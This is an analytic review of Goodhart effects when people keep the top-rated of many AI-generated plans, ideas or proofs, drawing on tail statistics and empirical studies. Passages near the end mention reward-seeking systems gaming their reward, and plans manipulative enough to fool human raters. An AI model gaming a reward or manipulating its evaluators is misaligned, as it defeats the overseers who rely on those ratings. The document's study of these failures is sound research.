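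Research on job performance has a similar problem with what it measures. O'Boyle and Aguinis define performance by results, such as output or sales, while Beck and colleagues define it by what employees do. Aguinis describes the two as related but distinct. Results also depend on factors such as a salesperson's territory, so sales can have a heavy tail even if how well people sell follows a Gaussian distribution. Beck and colleagues argue that many large departures from the Gaussian shape are artefacts of measurement.

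The cleanest way to separate skill from luck is to hold quality fixed and let luck vary. *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* describes a 2006 experiment in which Salganik and colleagues did this with an online music market. They offered the same 48 songs to eight separate groups of listeners, who could see only their own group's downloads. When the site displayed popular songs prominently, early popularity strongly affected the final ranking, and a song that independent raters had judged to be medium quality came first in one of the eight groups. Someone who saw only that group's chart could not have known that the song ranked first by luck.

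## Whether the true value of AI outputs is heavy-tailed enough for extreme selection to pay

Language models can write research plans by the thousand, so someone who wants a good plan can generate many and keep those that a rater scores highest. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa apply their theorems to this practice, with plans for AI alignment research in mind. V is what a plan would contribute to the future, S is the human rating, and X is the rater's error. Their argument has five steps:

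1. The AI draws documents at random, and people keep only those rated above a threshold.
2. The rater's error is independent of the plan's worth.
3. People can make the threshold as high as they like.
4. If V is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, the plans they keep are on average no better than random ones. The same happens if V is heavy-tailed and the error has a much heavier tail.
5. Nobody knows which kind of tail V has.

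Thomas and Kwa conclude that the safe course is to make the rater's errors light-tailed, because that works whether V is heavy-tailed or light-tailed. They add that, if the model is accurate, much of alignment is finding a rater that has light-tailed errors, can judge very complicated plans, and isn't itself dangerous. They connect this to a disagreement between alignment researchers, with John Wentworth on one side and Paul Christiano and Jan Leike on the other, about whether evaluating alignment proposals is much easier than writing good ones.

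The third step can't be literally true, because V and X both have a maximum. A document in the model is a string of 10,000 bits (roughly 200 words of text), and there are only about 10^3010 such strings. In practice, only the range of scores that sampling can reach matters. The model also makes "no better than random" sound worse than it need be, because a random string of bits is gibberish, while a random draw from a language model is one of its ordinary answers.

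The advice holds only if the errors have a tail lighter than exponential, and even then one careless review in a hundred can ruin selection at realistic thresholds.

### What extra samples are worth

The table assumes that the rater makes no errors. It shows the expected true value of the best of n independent samples when V is uniform between 0 and 1, standard Gaussian, or Pareto with tail index 2 and a minimum of 1.

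| Samples | Uniform V | Gaussian V | Pareto V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 56 |

If each sample drawn subtracts 0.01 from the value gained, in the same units, it is worth drawing 9 samples in the uniform case, about 40 in the Gaussian case and about 7,900 in the Pareto case. So the tail of V determines whether extreme selection is worth attempting, even before considering the rater.

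Many tasks limit how valuable an output can be. Correct translations of a contract are worth about the same, as are working fixes for a software bug, so after a few good attempts, more attempts add little.

The case for a heavy tail is strongest for outputs that people can copy or build on. A program can serve ten users or ten million, and a proof technique can settle one question or start a new field. The value of a research plan is also roughly the product of the problem's importance, the chance of success, and the number of people who use the result, and multiplying a few light-tailed factors can produce a heavy tail. But this argument is about research in general, and the plans one model writes for one prompt may vary less than human research as a whole.

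### Measurements of ideas and programs

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits a tail to the distribution of true value across many AI outputs. The closest studies measure something narrower.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 with 200 from business students. About 20 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas and 46% or 49% for GPT-4's, depending on whether the prompt included examples of good ideas. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4.

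That ratio of seven to one doesn't require a heavy tail. The spread was similar in all the groups, and two Gaussians of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart would give a ratio of 6.6 in the top tenth. Purchase intent, unlike sales, also can't have a heavy tail, because it can't exceed 100%.

The same paper contains a rough measure of rater error. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model reword the students' ideas and asked new customers to rate both versions, with no customer seeing both versions of the same idea. The two versions' average ratings had a correlation of 0.53. If rewording leaves an idea's appeal unchanged, and the errors in the two ratings are independent and equally large, this correlation is the share of rating variance that reflects real appeal. Under the Gaussian formula, an idea rated 20 points above average would then be about 11 points better than average.

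Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, came closer to measuring the value of ideas because they carried them out. Language models proposed changes to two training programs, an automated system wrote the code, and the researchers measured the results. In one task, training a small model to solve mathematics problems, the starting program reached 48.0% accuracy and the best of 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached 60.4%.

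The other task was to train a small language model to the lowest possible loss in a fixed time. The starting program had a loss of 3.255. In a search that built on earlier results, the new algorithms GPT-5 proposed had an average loss of 3.894, which was 0.64 worse than the starting program. The best reached 3.170, an improvement of 0.085. If these proposals have a long tail, it is mostly on the side of higher loss.

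How large the gains look depends on the units. The best recipe from any model lowered the loss by only 0.11, but it cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The human record was 2.1 minutes, so there was room for much better ideas. A recipe's value also depends on whether it works for larger models, which Si and colleagues did not test.

The results of the individual ideas have been published, so someone could fit a tail to them. One check is to measure how fast the best result improves with the number of independent samples. Going from 80 samples to 240 raises the expected best of a Gaussian variable, measured from its mean, by about 16%, and raises the expected best of a Pareto variable with tail index 2 by about 70%. A few hundred samples would still be weak evidence about the best in a million.

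Counting samples also overstates the number of different ideas. Si and colleagues trained another model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for ideas that worked. Before training, 51 of 128 ideas in one batch were versions of two proposals, and by the end 119 of 128 were. The average result improved, but the best did not. In the first step of Thomas and Kwa's argument, people keep the top of a fixed distribution. Training instead changes the distribution, and here it raised the average by reducing variety.

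Selection can also fail because the pool contains nothing good. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), generating and ranking research ideas produced no strong, distinct ideas. Strong ones appeared only after a further refinement step. The benchmark judged strength by a fixed rubric, though, so this is evidence more about ratings than about true value.

### Solved problems and formal proofs

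The difference between pass rate and value is clearest in mathematics. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of producing a correct proof. The chance of at least one correct proof is 63% after 100 attempts and 99.996% after 1,000. But if every correct proof of that problem is worth the same amount w, then V is either 0 or w, and attempts after the first success add nothing. A heavy tail can come only from differences between problems or from proofs that contain new ideas.

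The open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős have become a common test of AI. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 of these questions and human experts checked the results. They counted 13 as addressed. Five had apparently new solutions, and the AI had found existing solutions to the other eight in the literature. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. One of them was a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

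Later systems did better. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests AI on 68 open problems, chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. It concludes that a current system can solve open problems of genuine mathematical interest on its own. It also notes that the effect on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions, and that finding the right question is often harder than answering it. It does not assign a value to each solution.

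Even if the worth of open problems is heavy-tailed, the worth of solved ones may be less so, since the most valuable problems tend to be hard. Suppose worth has tail index a, and the chance of solving a problem of worth w falls like w^(−b). The density of worth among solved problems is then proportional to w^(−(a+1)) · w^(−b), so the tail index rises to a + b. With a = 1.5 and b = 1, it rises to 2.5. Better systems would lower b and make the tail heavier again.

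In many of these projects, a program called Lean checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows, so a plausible but invalid proof can't get a high score. This removes what may be the largest source of error in judging proofs. But checking changes only the distribution of X, not that of V, because the pool contains the same proofs and each is worth as much as before.

Some error also remains because Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not match the question the mathematician had in mind. Reviewers for *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems, rejected one formulation of Vaught's conjecture in logic because it follows trivially if one assumes the continuum hypothesis. Lean also doesn't check whether someone had already solved the problem or whether anyone cares about the answer.

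### Which tail is heavier?

Without measurements, people have argued from general experience. In a forum discussion, a commenter asked Kwa what happens when both true value and error are heavy-tailed. Kwa replied that almost anything can happen without an assumption about how the two are related. By default, he expected errors to be heavy-tailed, with a heavier tail than true value. He also expected errors to depend on true value, so the result would depend mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are. He didn't think an outcome that people had overrated by ten trillion points was likely to be especially good.

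The commenter thought that both tails were extremely heavy and of about the same order, and asked why the error's tail should be heavier. Kwa replied that Goodhart's law is common in practice, and that most metrics work only because people notice when they fail and fix them. He added that systems trained by reinforcement learning often find ways to get very high rewards without doing what their designers wanted. He conceded that errors might be smaller than true value if developers kept updating the reward model and it were as capable as the system it scored.

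If the commenter is right about the tails, and the error is independent of true value, extreme selection should work fairly well. For power laws whose tail indices differ by less than 1, the mean true value grows without limit as selection becomes more extreme, although most of the selected plans may be ordinary. The commenter was more pessimistic, concluding that without independence one can predict practically nothing.

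Kwa's reasons show that large errors exist, but they are weak evidence about how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. Metrics also fail when errors have a second peak or depend on true value. A system trained to seek reward also finds errors that random sampling might never produce. Kwa and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from the original model can't guard against heavy-tailed errors, but they found that the scores of two openly available reward models were broadly consistent with light tails.

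### Errors that depend on value

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that errors are independent of the true value V. It fails if a rater uses a scale from 0 to 10 and the worth of plans has no upper limit, because a plan worth 1,000 must then have an error of −990 or lower, while the error for a plan worth 5 must be between −5 and 5. Stretching the scale can preserve the ranking, but there is no particular reason to expect that any stretched scale would make the errors independent of V.

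El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that when scores S vary much less than true value V, a large positive error X = S − V usually means that an output with a disastrous V got an ordinary score. The upper tail of the error is then essentially the lower tail of V, and the harm from selecting on S may depend mainly on whether V has more extreme disasters or more extreme successes.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a review of Thomas and Kwa's post. Kosoy did not expect a proxy's errors to behave like independent noise, because people choose a proxy that works in ordinary circumstances, and it can become useless or misleading elsewhere. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world with more mannequins than people. Similarly, an expert who can usually judge research proposals might misjudge one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation.

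This could matter more than the tails. Suppose ordinary plans have standard Gaussian true values and errors, but one plan in a million has a true value of −5 and is so persuasive that it always gets the top rating. The expected true value of the winner is then 2.28 with 1,000 samples, 2.65 with 10,000, 2.33 with 100,000 and −1.90 with a million. Someone who tested the rater on a few thousand plans would probably never see the problem.

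El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar failure in a simulated recommendation system. Each candidate was an algorithm with a single adjustable number, and V was a user's satisfaction over 100 recommendations. The score came from the same simulation, except that it underestimated how strongly past recommendations change a user's tastes. Across all candidates, V and the score had a correlation of 0.8. Among 100,000 candidates, the highest V was 56,539, but the candidate with the highest score had a V of only 986. They present this as a suggestive example rather than evidence about real systems.

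Their Theorem 6 is the most extreme result of this kind. It is the case described earlier in which −V is exponential, the noise has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, and the threshold mean still falls without limit. The noise has tail index 3 + 1/(1 − v) for a candidate with true value v, so the index is 4 when v = 0 and falls towards 3 for the worst candidates. At a high threshold t, a candidate with true value −u appears among those selected with a weight of roughly

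exp(−u − ln t/(1 + u)).

The first term reflects how rare such candidates are, and the second reflects their heavier noise. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives 1 + u = √(ln t), so the most common true value among those selected is about 1 − √(ln t). This goes to minus infinity, but extremely slowly. At a threshold a million times the scale of the noise, which fewer than one candidate in 10^20 would reach, the mean is roughly −3.5, down from −1 before selection. The theorem shows that unbiased errors with a fixed variance do not prevent selection from doing harm in the limit, but it is poor evidence that ordinary selection would do much harm.

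A stronger link between error and value acts much faster. Majka and El-Mhamdi let V be exponential with mean 1 and make large errors more likely when V is small. For a candidate with true value v, the chance that the noise exceeds x is

exp(−v((x/η)^a − 1)) for x above η.

Averaged over all candidates, the noise follows a Pareto distribution with tail index a and minimum η. Among candidates that pass a high threshold t, the mean true value is about (η/t)^a. As t rises, this mean falls towards 0, the lowest possible true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that it falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one would expect.

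That comparison holds the threshold fixed, but a lighter tail also means that fewer candidates pass. The share that passes is also about (η/t)^a, so at high thresholds the mean true value is about equal to that share, whatever the tail index. The tail index therefore makes no difference to someone who decides in advance how many candidates to keep. With a = 2 and η = 1, a threshold of 100 keeps one candidate in 10,000, and the mean true value of those kept is about 0.0001.

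Their results for correlated Gaussians change in the same way. They find that when V has more variance than the noise, a negative covariance between the two raises the mean true value of outputs that score above a given threshold. If V has variance 1 and the noise 0.25, each extra point on a high threshold adds about 0.94 to that mean when the covariance is −0.2, and 0.73 when it is +0.2. But the negative covariance also makes high scores rarer. If one keeps the top 1% instead, the mean is 2.31 with the negative covariance, 2.38 with none and 2.49 with the positive one. Most people who select from AI outputs keep a fixed number, so in this example they do better when the errors tend to favor better plans.

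Kwa's earlier counterexample, in which only candidates with V between −1 and 1 have any noise, supports this. The threshold mean rises towards 1, reaching 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.77 at 20. If every candidate had the same noise, the mean at a threshold of 10 would be 2.1. Rating the best candidates perfectly therefore makes the outcome worse, because they lose to mediocre candidates whose scores are raised by lucky errors. Kwa took this as a sign that success with light-tailed errors is fragile, since it relies on raters overrating excellent candidates as much as poor ones.

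Dependence can also help. Thomas and Kwa suggest that some very good plans, such as formal proofs, may be easier to evaluate than others. Kwa's counterexample shows that accurate ratings for good outputs aren't enough, but proof checking also rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they look. Research plans have no such checker. The closest substitute is to carry them out, as 43 researchers did with randomly assigned ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). After execution, reviewers' scores fell significantly more for AI-written ideas than for those by human experts, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. In a mixed pool, the errors in the first ratings would have favoured the ideas that turned out worse.
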